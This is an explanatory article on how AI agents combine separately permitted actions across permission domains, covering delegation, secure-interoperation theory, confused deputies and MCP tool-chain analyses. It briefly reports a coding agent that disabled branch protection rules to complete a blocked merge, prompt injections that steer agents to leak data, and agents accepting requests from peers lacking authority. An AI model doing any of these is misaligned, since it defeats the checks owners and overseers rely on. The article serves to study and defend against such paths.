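# Cross-domain permission paths in AI agents: how separately permitted actions combine

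## Permission domains and the paths between them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through other software, often without a person approving each step. In an office, one agent may have access to mail, shared folders, chat, source code and payments. Each of these systems checks the agent's requests only against its own rules about who may do what. A cross-domain permission path is a series of actions across several such systems in which the local rules allow each action, but nobody decided to allow the outcome.

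People have always been able to combine separate permissions. A clerk with keys to two rooms, for example, can carry a file from one to the other, but organisations rely on the clerk to know which files should stay where they are. Agents work faster than clerks, and companies install them largely to read in one place and write in another.

### Principals, grants and tool calls

In access control, a *principal* is a person, program or agent to which an organisation gives permissions and attributes actions. A *grant* is a permission that a principal holds. It can be a role (a bundle of permissions that goes with a job) or an access token (data that a program presents to show that it may use a service). OAuth is the common standard for issuing such tokens, and an OAuth *scope* is the part of a token that names what its holder may do, such as read a calendar or post messages. Scopes tend to be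 coarse. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, in *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), list coarse scopes and broad roles among the old problems that agents will make worse.

*Delegation* means letting another principal act with some of one's own authority, as when a person connects an assistant to a mailbox. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026), a draft that has since expired, would require credentials to identify both the agent and the person behind it. A system could then apply a rule such as "agent X, acting for user Y, may read this". According to Fisher and Galluzzo, in practice many people give the agent their own password or account, so the system cannot distinguish the agent from the person.

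Agents act through *tool calls*. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a tool call as a structured request, written by the model, to run a named function with particular parameters. Ordinary software then carries out the request. A *per-action check* decides whether to allow one such call without considering the rest of the path. Agents now use many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. In July 2026 the MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An MCP tool can carry a label such as "read-only", but these labels are hints, and the agent's software must distrust them unless they come from a trusted server (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

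A tool's output goes into the model's *context*, the text the model works from, which holds instructions, documents and earlier tool results together. *Prompt injection* is text in material an agent reads, such as an incoming email, that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction.

### What makes a domain, and what makes a crossing

Security people have long divided systems into domains. NIST's glossary gives several definitions of *security domain*, most of which are based on a common policy, a single authority, or both. The Australian Signals Directorate's definition adds rules about how secret the data is and who may receive it. Combining these definitions gives a *permission domain*, which is a set of resources and actions that one policy governs, under one owner who decides who may do what.

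A domain is defined by its owner and policy, so its boundaries may not match those of a product. One office suite can hold dozens of domains, because the personnel department owns one folder and a project lead owns another. Two products from different vendors can form a single domain if the same owner runs both under the same policy. King and colleagues similarly describe trust domains as scopes of policy and governance, and note that sharing a protocol does not put two agents in the same trust domain.

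A *cross-domain permission path* is a sequence of actions, each allowed by the local policy, that passes through at least two permission domains with different policies, data boundaries or separation-of-duties rules. The *crossing* is the point where the agent uses data or authority from one domain in another. These are working definitions, and an auditor might well draw some of the boundaries elsewhere.

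Permission domains can differ in policy. In many companies, any employee can file a support ticket, but only operations staff can restart a server. If a company has an agent read tickets and gives it the operations role so that it can fix things, anyone who can file a ticket may now be able to cause a restart. Ticket filers would then gain authority they didn't have, even though no sensitive data has moved.

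Permission domains can differ in their data boundaries, the rules about which people or systems may receive a given body of data. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain et al., 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant whose user lets it share when they are free or busy, but not why. The assistant has to read the calendar and send a proposal to the other participants. If the proposal mentions that Tuesday is out because of a confidential interview, the assistant has disclosed a reason that was supposed to stay in the calendar.

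Separation of duties requires more than one independent party to complete a sensitive task. The standard violation, which appears in Okta's *The risk of conflicting access* (2025), is letting one finance employee both create and approve vendor payments. With an AI agent, the same conflict can arise even when no employee holds both rights. Suppose a clerk connects an agent to the purchasing system, a controller connects the same agent to the payment system, and each is authorized to do so. Two people still handle each payment on paper, but one agent now does both parts of the work.

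### The personnel folder

Suppose a company gives its managers an office assistant. A manager planning the next quarter asks it to work out who will be available and post an update for the project team. In the personnel folder, the assistant finds a note that an engineer will be on medical leave from March, and it includes this in the update.

| Step | Action | Domain and owner | What allowed it |
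| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The manager asks for a staffing update | The assistant, under the IT department | Company policy lets managers delegate reading and posting to it |
| 2 | The assistant opens files in the restricted personnel folder | Personnel records, under human resources | The folder's access list includes the manager, whose authority the assistant is using |
| 3 | The assistant writes a summary | None: the text is in its context | No system makes an access decision at this point |
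| 4 | The assistant posts the summary to the project channel | The project workspace, under the project lead | Any member may post, the manager is a member, and the assistant's token includes the posting scope |

Human resources has a rule that only its own staff and the employee's line manager may receive information from personnel files. The channel has thirty members, including two contractors. After step 4, all thirty members can read about a colleague's medical leave.

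Opening the folder was permitted because the manager needs those files to plan. Posting was also permitted, since the channel's policy covers who may post but not where the content came from. Together, the two steps broke a human resources rule, in a workspace that human resources does not run and probably cannot see. An administrator checking either system's logs would find an ordinary entry.

The folder's access list enforced only the part of that rule about who may open a file. The staff handbook covers what a reader may do with the contents afterwards, and the company was relying on the manager to have read it. When the manager delegated read access to the assistant, the assistant did not receive the handbook. The handbook could be added to the assistant's instructions, and a good model would probably follow it most of the time. But the folder's confidentiality would then depend on the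 model's judgement, while human resources may still believe that it depends on the access list.

It isn't always clear whether a path has broken a rule. If the update had said only that the team would be one engineer short from March, whether it complied would have depended on whether readers could guess who was meant. In NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) put the general version of this problem to the public as an open question: how to judge the sensitivity of data once an agent has aggregated it, and whether the user may see the combined answer. The page for their NCCoE project, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists its status as soliciting comments, with a draft project description to come later.

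### What the term leaves out

Many agents have too much access, which is a different problem from cross-domain permission paths. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber agencies in five countries, gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only the requesting user's. This case involves one domain, one owner and one excessive grant. The owner can find the problem by looking at the calendar system alone and fix it by narrowing the grant.

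The two problems often occur together. In a scenario from the same guidance, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage but would not have removed every path, because an agent that reads contracts and pays the matching invoices needs some access to both contracts and payment systems.

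The term also excludes any crossing that an owner with authority over it has reviewed and approved. If human resources and finance agree to send salary figures to the payroll system once a month, and write down which fields and for what purpose, they have authorized the whole sequence. Their approval covers only what they reviewed. If an agent with access to payroll starts quoting those salaries in budget memos, that is a new crossing that neither department has approved.

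### Useful paths, and harm without an attacker

A path between domains can be harmless. For example, an assistant crosses from one domain to another when it puts sales figures that the whole company may see into a slide deck for one team. Much of the value of office agents comes from crossings like this. Booth and colleagues list managing calendars, drafting policy documents and preparing recommendations for decisions as likely uses, and note that such agents will need access to multiple data sources. A company that forbade every crossing would have a separate assistant for each application.

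A path can cause harm without an attacker. In the personnel example, nobody planted an instruction, and the model did roughly what the manager asked. Pandey and colleagues also assume in their analysis that the agent has not been jailbroken and breaks no local rule.

*Most risky AI agent behavior needs no attacker* (Zorz, 2026) reports on 74,037 findings of medium risk or higher that the vendor Pluto Security drew from AI conversations in September and October 2026. In 55% of them, an agent had used tools it legitimately held in a way that put data or systems at risk. Prompt injection that hijacked an agent's goal made up under 1%. In one case, a coding agent was supposed to merge a developer's change, but the rules protecting that branch of the project blocked it. The agent turned the rules off, completed the merge, and turned them back on.

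These figures are not a count of cross-domain paths, because Pluto's category of tool misuse is broader and would presumably include an agent that deletes the wrong folder inside a single system. The share for prompt injection may be low partly because successful injections are hard to recognise in a log. Even so, defending only against hijacked agents would not address most of what Pluto found.

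### Reviews that stop at the edge of one application

The security industry calls something close to this a *toxic combination*, a term that predates AI agents. Oropall (2015), writing for IBM, used it for employees who keep their old access as they change jobs and end up with two permissions that create a conflict of interest. Vendors have since extended the term to software and agents, though NHIMG, which publishes a glossary covering the identities of both, acknowledges that definitions vary. In an April 2026 article for The Hacker News, the security vendor Reco applied it to a breakdown of permissions between two or more applications, where an agent, an integration or an OAuth grant connects them and no application's owner authorized the risk.

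A toxic combination is similar to a cross-domain permission path, but it is a set of permissions that a principal holds and may not use for years, whereas a path is something the principal does. A toxic combination is also bad by definition, while a path can be harmless. *Bounded Agents* (2026) calls the harmful cases "unsafe composition" and gives the example of reading a confidential document and then sending an external message. Pandey and colleagues use "compositional authorization failure" for behaviour that passes every local check but violates a policy covering the whole.

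The Reco article is useful mainly for explaining why companies miss these combinations. Organisations check permissions through access reviews, in which an application's owner checks who can do what in it, and most reviews still cover one application at a time. For example, a developer might install an MCP connector so that a code editor can post snippets to a Slack channel. The Slack administrator approves the bot, and the editor's administrator approves the outgoing connection. Neither approves the link between source code and company chat, because neither owns it. The link works in both directions, so confidential code can end up in Slack, and text that somebody planted in Slack can end up in the editor's context.

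Reco sells a product that looks for such links, so it has an interest in the problem being large, but *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) makes the same argument on theoretical grounds. Each permission in a chain can look harmless while the whole chain creates a risk that reviewing each permission separately will miss. The paper also describes an agent that cannot read sensitive data itself but can approve access for someone else. A reviewer who searches only for principals with access to the data will not find that agent.

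Ten applications need ten individual reviews, but they form 45 pairs, or 90 if each direction is counted separately, as the Slack example suggests it should be. Longer chains add more. These are too many to review by hand, and many organisations have not finished reviewing even the individual applications. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a survey by the vendor Syskit of 327 people responsible for Microsoft 365 at British and American organisations. Only 43% had completed a thorough review of permissions before they deployed AI tools on that data, and 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access. A key concern for 47% was sites and groups without an accountable owner, which leave nobody responsible for the content where a path begins.

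One proposal is to give the agent itself an owner. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio, quoted in Zorz's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026), argues that the business leader who approved the agent's use should answer for its results, while the head of security decides what it can access. An owner could at least see both ends of a path, but would still need human resources to agree before the assistant carried anything out of the personnel folder, and would have to know that the assistant could reach the folder.

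## Why secure systems can become insecure when connected

Even a perfect review of each application would miss some paths, because connecting two systems can give people access that neither system allowed on its own. Gong and Qian (1993) formulated this problem mathematically in *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation*, with linked databases as their main application.

In their model, a system is a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. Each point stands for a person and that person's one file. An arrow from Alice to Bob means that Alice may read Bob's file. Access also passes along chains of arrows. If Alice can read Bob's file and Bob can read Charles's, Alice has indirect access to Charles's file, since Bob could copy it into his own. An administrator connects two systems by adding arrows between them.

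Gong and Qian set two conditions for a secure connection. The *principle of autonomy* requires that any access permitted within one system stay permitted after the systems are connected. The *principle of security* requires that any access denied within one system stay denied. Both principles cover direct and indirect access. New access between people in different systems is acceptable unless someone has explicitly forbidden it.

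### The merger example

A research organisation lets Alice, a project supervisor, read Bob's files, but Bob may not read hers. A corporation then buys the organisation. Charles is the corporation's vice president for research, and his secretary, Diana, can read his files. After the merger, the administrators consider two new links. One would let Charles read Alice's project papers, and the other would let Bob read Diana's file cabinet.

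```
Research organisation            Corporation

     Alice  <----- new link -----  Charles
       |                              ^
       |                              |
       v                              |
      Bob   ------ new link ----->  Diana

Forbidden access: Bob to Alice
Path that allows it: Bob -> Diana -> Charles -> Alice
```

Each arrow points from a reader to the files they can read. With both links in place, Bob can reach Alice's files through Diana and Charles, even though his own organisation denies him those files and neither organisation has changed its access list.

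The four arrows form a loop, so they also cause a second violation. Charles can now reach Diana's files through Alice and Bob, although the corporation's own graph only allowed Diana to read his. Removing either of the new links would fix both problems.

### Testing a connection is easy

A computer can find such violations with a standard operation called the *transitive closure*, which adds a direct arrow wherever a path already exists. The test has three steps:

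1. Compute the transitive closure of each system on its own.
2. Put all the systems and the new links into one graph, leave out any link that someone has explicitly forbidden, and compute its transitive closure.
3. Compare the two for every pair of people in the same system. If the combined graph has an arrow that the system's own closure lacks, the connection is insecure.

Let Aᵢ be the arrows of system i, F the new links and R the forbidden links. The combined graph is B = (A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ ∪ F) − R. The connection is secure if, for every system i, the closure of B, restricted to that system's members, contains nothing outside the closure of Aᵢ. B keeps every arrow inside each system, so the principle of autonomy holds automatically.

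In the merger example, the research organisation's closure has one arrow between its two members, from Alice to Bob. The combined closure also has an arrow from Bob to Alice, which is the violation.

The running time grows at most with the cube of the number of people, so doubling the number multiplies the work by at most about eight. For 10,000 people, that is roughly a trillion elementary steps, which an ordinary server can handle. In practice, the hard part is getting a complete graph to test.

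### Repairing it well is hard

If the test finds a violation, an administrator can always restore security by deleting every new link, but this disconnects the systems. Gong and Qian proved that restoring security while keeping as many links as possible is an NP-complete problem, which means no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

Loops make it hard to restore security to connected systems. Suppose that every system has just two people, and the first may read the second's file. Any loop that runs through such a system lets the second person read the first's file, which the system forbids. Restoring security then means deleting the fewest links that will break every loop. This is the feedback arc set problem, which computer scientists had already shown to be NP-complete. One deletion can break several loops, and how many it breaks depends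 on which other links are gone, so an administrator can't judge the links one at a time.

An easy way to get a secure result is to start with no links, try them one by one, and keep each link that passes the test. At the end, no rejected link can be added back without causing a violation. But the result depends on the order in which the links are tried, and it can be far from the best. Suppose that Diana can read the files of twenty executives, and that each of them needs to read Alice's project papers. If the administrator tries Bob's link to Diana first, it passes. Each of the twenty executives' links would then complete a path from Bob to Alice, so all twenty are rejected, though they could have been kept if Bob's link had been left out.

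Approximation doesn't fully solve this problem. Gong and Qian showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within any fixed number of links of the best. The best result also depends on whether the goal is to keep the most links or the most access. In a version of the merger example with more links, deleting one link keeps the most links, but deleting two others instead keeps more access overall, because the link this preserves opens more indirect routes.

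These results describe the worst case, and real organisations may face easier ones. In *Reasoning About Secure Interoperation Using Soft Constraints*, Bistarelli, Foley and O'Sullivan treat the repair as a constraint problem so that they can draw on decades of work on general-purpose solvers. They note that constraint problems are also NP-complete in general, but that people still solve them in practice. They also criticise earlier tests for looking for only one vulnerability, because an administrator choosing between repairs would want to see them all.

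### What the model leaves out

Gong and Qian restricted their model heavily. Each person owns exactly one file, people can only read other people's files, no two people can read each other's, and permissions never change. They did this to strengthen the hardness results, since a problem that is hard in such a simple setting is at least as hard in a realistic one. But the restrictions also make the test less realistic. Real users can write to shared folders, start programs and approve requests. Some can change who has access, so a graph that passes the test may fail it later.

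The model also treats access as transitive, but Alice reaches Charles's file only if Bob copies something from it, which he might never do. Bistarelli and colleagues note that access control need not be transitive in practice, and their framework lets an administrator specify where it is. Treating every chain as transitive is cautious, but it flags many paths that nobody will use.

Separation of duties is also missing. *Secure Interoperation in a Multidomain Environment Employing RBAC Policies* (Shafiq, Joshi and colleagues, 2005) added it. RBAC stands for role-based access control. An administrator connects two organisations by mapping a role in one to a role in the other, so that anyone with the first role also gets the permissions of the second.

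Shafiq and colleagues look for three kinds of violation:

- A person gains a role in their own organisation that the organisation never gave them.
- One person holds two roles that must stay separate.
- Two people who must not hold the same role at the same time both hold it.

The running example links a county's treasurer and clerk offices. A junior tax collection clerk in the treasurer's office gets the permissions of a property tax clerk in the clerk's office. The property tax clerk gets the permissions of a full tax collection clerk in the treasurer's office. The junior clerk therefore gains a senior colleague's permissions through the clerk's office, the same loop as in the merger. Other mappings let a single manager combine tax assessment with tax billing, which the treasurer's office keeps separate.

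One way to repair an insecure connection between organisations is to write it as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables here are all 0 or 1. Each variable records whether a particular user may have a particular role. The program maximises access between organisations while obeying every security rule. For three county offices, it had almost 1,500 constraints. The solution deleted five role mappings and kept 102 cases in which a user had a role in another office.

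Their method also lets an organisation give up some autonomy in exchange for more sharing. In one small example, a connection would stop a user from holding two roles together, which the user's own organisation had always allowed. This would cut that organisation's internal access from six cases to five, a loss of about 17%. An administrator can set a limit on such losses. But solving the program can take exponential time, and the administrator has to solve it again whenever an organisation joins, leaves or changes its policy. Repairing one pair of organisations at a time takes less computation but may give up links unnecessarily, as with the easy method above.

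### Adding an agent to the graph

In all these models, an administrator decides which links to add, whereas an agent adds links as a side effect of the permissions it is granted. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) represents permissions as a directed graph in which the agent is a node with its own edges to the resources it can use.

In the personnel folder example, the graph has an arrow from the assistant to the folder. It also has an arrow from each member of the project channel to the assistant, because members can read whatever the assistant posts. A contractor in the channel therefore has a path to the personnel folder through the assistant.

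Whether Gong and Qian's test reports this path depends on what the company puts in the graph. Their principle of security protects only the rules inside each system. A contractor with no account in the personnel system doesn't appear in that system's graph, so the path counts as new access between systems, which is allowed unless someone has forbidden it. In the original model, forbidding a link rules out only direct access. Gong and Qian mention a stricter reading that also rules out indirect access, and say that the test would still run in polynomial time. A company with agents needs the stricter reading because it wants to prevent contractors from learning what is in the folder by any route.

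One of their results is that if all connections run through one central system, like the spokes of a wheel, the whole is secure whenever each spoke is secure. The same is true of any tree-shaped layout. It is not true of rings, where every link can be secure by itself and still help to complete a forbidden path. An agent connected to ten applications looks like the centre of a wheel, but the layout can still have rings, because most employees have accounts in several of those applications. If the company treats those accounts as belonging to the same person, each such employee is another link between the applications, and checking each connection separately is not enough.

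The graph also needs arrows for the people who can give the agent instructions. Shamir (2026), in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, notes that the identity that invokes an agent may differ from the identity the agent acts as. A list of what each user can open directly would then leave out what that user can reach by asking the agent. Shamir writes for SpecterOps, whose product BloodHound Enterprise builds access graphs and searches them for routes an attacker could take. This search applies the basic idea of the 1993 test to permissions that a company already has. The product covers identity providers, cloud platforms and applications, according to Help Net Security's *SpecterOps brings AWS attack path management and AI to hybrid identity security* (2026).

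### Counting the crossings

An agent that can read and write in n permission domains can carry data from any of them to any other, which gives n(n − 1) directed pairs. Four domains give 12 pairs, the ten applications give 90, and an eleventh would add 20 more. Without an agent, someone would have to build an integration for each pair, whereas the agent needs only one connection per domain.

The formula assumes that the agent can read and write in every domain. An agent that can read in ten domains but write in only one has nine crossings. Removing write access that an agent doesn't need is therefore an effective way to reduce the number of crossings. The formula also counts only single crossings, and with ten domains there are 720 ways to pass through three different ones in order.

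Most of these crossings are only possibilities. Some join domains whose policies don't differ in any way that matters. Others can't happen because the output of one tool is useless as input to the next, or because the agent never sees it. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for *skills*, packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when it needs them. Among 1,062 popular skills that a public marketplace had marked as clean, linking every output to every input of a compatible type gave 1,047,207 connections.

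The method then required evidence in the skill's files that the agent could see the output and supply the input. Only 1.48% of the type-compatible pairs passed. A search for connections that could lead to a harmful action, followed by further checks, left 13 chains. Among all 13,598 clean skills in the collection, the method found 612 chains. In 84 of these, a commercial scanner that examines one skill at a time had rated every skill safe.

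The count of 13 chains is almost certainly too low. Li and colleagues drew 500 candidates at random from the graph built on types alone and tried each in three agent frameworks. The harmful action happened in 18% of those trials, and in 44% of the trials on one framework. The strict method kept at most 13 of those 500 candidates, so it must have thrown out many that work. In similar trials with the same model, the 612 chains worked 86% of the time. The strict method is good at picking out chains that work, but its count is a poor guide to how many exist.

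The trials don't measure how often agents take these crossings in everyday work, because the researchers planted material designed to set off the chain and counted a chain as working if either of two attempts succeeded. A company would need records of its own agents' actions to know which of 90 possible crossings they use in a normal week.

### Finding the missing arrows

Access lists show which tools an agent may use, but not whether one tool's output can become another's input. The source code doesn't show this either. When one function calls another, the call appears in the program, and analysis software can follow it. But two tools on an MCP server usually don't call each other. The agent calls one, reads the result, and then decides to call the other, so the connection between them exists only while the agent is running.

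*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built to recover these arrows on a large scale. The system finds the code behind each tool on a server and uses a language model to summarise what the tool takes in and what it can affect. For every ordered pair of tools on the server, the model then checks whether the first could produce something the second uses, such as a file or a database record, or could set up a condition the second needs. If either is true, the system adds an arrow for that pair.

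Ordinary code then searches the graph for chains of up to four tools. Each chain must start with a tool that accepts untrusted input, end with one that can affect the server or the network, and pass data between tools at least once. For each remaining candidate, the model writes a test with an effect that an observer could check. The researchers call the result a report and count it as confirmed only after a person has reproduced the effect in an isolated environment.

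The researchers collected 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools between April and July 2025. The system produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) involved a chain of tools and the rest involved single tools. To find out how many reports were right, they checked all 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers.

| Reports in the 100-server sample | Checked | Confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single tool | 130 | 105 |
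| Chain of tools | 20 | 19 |
| Total | 150 | 124 (83%) |

They also ran the last tool of each of the 19 confirmed chains by itself, from the same starting state. None reproduced the effect, which is good evidence that the harm came from the combination. Three existing scanners found no chains in the sample. A language model that read the raw code without the rest of the system found six, all of which the full system also found.

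The researchers say that the 8,422 figure is not a count of confirmed flaws. The 19 confirmed chains came from only nine of the 100 servers. Servers with 50 or more tools produced about 31% of the chain reports overall but none of the 20 in the sample, so the system's accuracy on those servers is unknown. Some of the 26 unconfirmed reports may be real, because the researchers couldn't always supply the accounts or services a test needed.

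The system also misses some flaws. It couldn't locate the code for about 11% of the tools and left them out. When the researchers switched off its filters, they confirmed 44 more findings in the sample, eight of them chains. But they had to check 519 reports instead of 150, and they couldn't confirm about two-thirds of the 519. The share of real flaws that the system catches is unknown because nobody has a full list of them.

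A bigger gap for cross-domain paths is that the system looks only at chains within one server, and a single server will often belong to a single permission domain. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 MCP servers for tools that can bring in outside text, read private data, or send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data through an agent. The study found at least one such tool on 370 servers but all three kinds on only two, which suggests that most complete chains would have to span several servers, where the system doesn't look. The researchers built nine chains across servers, and eight of them leaked data at least once in ten attempts.

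Zha and colleagues left out chains across servers because tools on different servers can share data through files, web requests, prompts or credentials, which makes the analysis harder to scale and to reproduce. Including these chains would also require knowing which servers each user has connected, which a public collection of server code doesn't show. Cost is probably not the main obstacle. At the reported price of about $0.0004 per ordered pair of tools, querying all 8,010 pairs for a user with ten servers of nine tools each would cost a little over $3.

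## How one agent combines separate grants of authority

Each arrow in a permission graph depends on whose authority the agent is using, and a single agent often has several kinds. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft describes an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk alone, but together they let the agent correlate data across systems and take actions that nobody authorized as a whole. Microsoft adds that teams often can't say whether such an agent acts under its own identity, a user's delegated authority, or a mix of the two.

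### Where an agent's authority comes from

Microsoft's arrangements are a convenient example because the company documents them in detail. Its identity service, Entra, issues the access tokens that programs present to other systems. The *subject* of a token is the person or program it was issued to.

| Source of authority | Name the target system sees | Policy that applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A user's delegated token | The user, with the agent recorded as the one acting | The user's permissions, limited to what the agent was also granted |
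| The agent's own service identity | The agent | The agent's permissions, whoever asked |
| The builder's credentials | The person who built the agent | The builder's permissions, whoever asked |
| A sub-agent | Whoever its credential names | Depends on that credential |

Delegation is the most common arrangement. According to Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities*, to restrict a delegated agent, an administrator must assign the policy to the agent's users, because the user is the subject of the token. Each token works for only one target system, so an agent that calls two MCP servers typically needs two tokens, and Entra evaluates each request separately.

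An agent uses its own identity when no user is present, as with a report that runs every night. It may also do so when users have no access to the target system, as in Microsoft's example of an agent that calls an internal text-message service. An agent using its own identity can't complete an extra sign-in step as a person could, so an administrator's only control is to block it. Microsoft Entra's access policies don't apply if the agent connects with an API key, a fixed secret that bypasses Entra.

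The builder's credentials are easier to overlook. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, a builder can connect a tool using a personal account. Everyone who uses the agent reaches that tool as the builder, and may get information that only the builder is allowed to see. The setting that permits this is on by default. An administrator can turn it off, but agents that run on a schedule will then fail, because every tool call will need a signed-in user.

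An agent can hand part of its task to another agent, called a *sub-agent*. The sub-agent may receive a narrower version of the first agent's authority or bring its own credentials. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) warns that independent credentials and separate memories create more opportunities for authority to drift from what the user delegated.

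An MCP server can hide all of these distinctions. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* that the systems behind such a server authorize requests on the server's identity alone and have no way to identify the agent making the request. A server that one user has approved may therefore carry out requests from somebody else's agent. Of the 6,137 servers they analysed, 46.4% had authorization that was missing, cached or reused from one call to the next. Some of this comes from using one server for two jobs. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) explains that the same server may have to run one call as the user who made it and the next as a service account.

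### The confused deputy

Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses one party's authority to serve another. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the timesharing company Tymshare. The operators let the compiler write anywhere in its own directory because it collected usage statistics in a file there. The company's billing file was in the same directory, so the compiler could write to that too.

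Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write there, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records with its output.

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources". It was supposed to use its own licence to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which authority to use for each write. The code was correct when it was written but became wrong when the operators added the licence, and discovering this would have required checking every place where the compiler wrote a file.

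Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use. Some applications soon needed more than two, and others needed authority over things other than files. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, references that both identify a resource and permit its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file unless the user already had one.

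An AI agent with several grants of authority is in the same position as the compiler. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* defines the problem as an agent accessing a resource that it is allowed to access but the user who gave the command is not. For example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and the agent looks it up with its own administrative rights. The agent that reads support tickets and can restart servers is another example.

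The compiler used its two authorities at fixed places in its code, where a programmer could have labelled them, but an agent decides which calls to make as it works. It may also ask another agent for help. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission sending a request to an agent that has it, and the second agent accepting the request as legitimate. Language models are prone to accepting such requests because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind a prompt.

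One remedy is to tie authority to the request that started the work. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) requires the authority at every later step to be a subset of what the original request carried. Under this rule, an agent can't use a privilege just because it has it.

### What the user's permissions do and don't limit

Many systems already apply a simple version of this rule. Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* states that an application with delegated permissions "can never have more privileges than the signed-in user". Its effective permissions are only those that both the user and the application have.

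The manager and the office assistant from the personnel example show how this works, with one extra permission on each side:

```
Manager may:     read personnel folder, post to channel, approve leave
Assistant may:   read personnel folder, post to channel, restart server

Union:           read personnel folder, post to channel,
                 approve leave, restart server
Intersection:    read personnel folder, post to channel
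```

If the assistant could use the union of its own permissions and the manager's, the manager could restart a server by asking the assistant to do it. Limiting the assistant to the intersection prevents this escalation and so defends against the confused deputy problem. It also prevents the assistant from approving leave, which the manager may do but never delegated.

But the intersection still permits reading the folder and posting to the channel, and those two steps were enough to disclose the engineer's medical leave. A path survives the intersection whenever every action in it belongs to both sets. The intersection is computed one action at a time, so it can't enforce the human resources rule, which applies to a combination of actions. Removing either permission would close the path, but the manager needs both for ordinary work.

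*DelegateGuard* (2026) describes a system in which each delegation can only narrow the authority it passes on. This stops an agent from gaining authority or sending data to a destination outside its grant. But the paper also proves that no monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends can prevent leaks to a destination that is both authorized and visible to outsiders. The project channel, with its two contractors, is one such destination. A monitor that sees only "post to channel" must treat a meeting reminder and a medical note the same way.

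The safeguard also covers only delegated tokens. An agent that uses its own identity or its builder's credentials isn't limited to the rights of the person asking. Applying that limit everywhere would often make the agent useless. For example, if someone can file tickets but not restart servers, an agent limited to that person's rights couldn't restart a server to fix the problem in the ticket.

Mixing identities can even create a path that no single principal had. Suppose an agent reads the personnel folder with the manager's token and then sends the data in a text message under its own identity. The manager can't use the text-message service, and the agent's own identity can't open the folder. Each call is within the permissions of the identity behind it, but together they send personnel data where neither identity could have sent it alone. This breaks the rule that an agent may not exceed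 its user's permissions, even though the agent used the manager's token only for something the manager was allowed to do.

Microsoft's July guidance recommends analysing an agent's permissions in aggregate for this reason, and using separate roles or tools for reading and writing. It also describes how agents get so much access. A team gives an agent a broad read-only role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants more than the new task needs instead of redesigning the role.

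Companies used to rely on people's judgement to limit how they combined separate permissions, such as a clerk's keys to two rooms. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) observes that the internet's authorization model "still assumes a human at the end of every session".

Ordinary applications had a different safeguard, the administrator's judgement of how they would behave. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* explains that an administrator who lets an application update every user's profile is judging that it will do the right things. That is reasonable for a program whose code always handles profiles in the same way. Wei and Xiong argue that companies deploy agents for behaviour that nobody specified in advance, which leaves the administrator with much less to base that judgement on.

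### Restrictions that disappear between systems

Even a limit that someone did write down can get lost on the way to the system that should enforce it. Wei and Xiong follow one instruction through three stages:

1. The user's policy is "send this summary to Alice".
2. The agent receives a credential that means "may send mail".
3. The mail service checks that the credential is valid.

Each stage checks something, but by the end nothing restricts what the agent sends or who receives it. An instruction hidden in a document could cause the agent to copy the summary to Bob, and the mail service would accept the message.

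Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, similarly complains that limits such as "read-only" rarely carry over when tokens pass between organisations. Kolhe runs product strategy for AI agents at Okta, which sells identity software, but the complaint is consistent with Wei and Xiong's analysis.

Wei and Xiong formalize this observation as a theorem about a call that passes two checkpoints in a row. Let R₁ be the set of effects that the first checkpoint permits, and R₂ the set that the second is supposed to permit. The second checkpoint uses its own vocabulary, so it enforces a translation of R₂, written τ(R₂). The chain permits only effects in R₁ ∩ τ(R₂).

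In the model, a translation may drop a restriction but may not add a new permission, so τ(R₂) is at least as large as R₂. Suppose the first checkpoint allows the summary to go to Alice or Bob, and the second should allow only Alice. If the mail service cannot express a limit on recipients, τ(R₂) includes Alice, Bob and everyone else. The chain then permits both Alice and Bob, although it should permit only Alice.

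If the translation τ(R₂) permits exactly what R₂ did, and any labels on the data arrive unchanged, the chain enforces exactly R₁ ∩ R₂. The same result holds for chains of any length.

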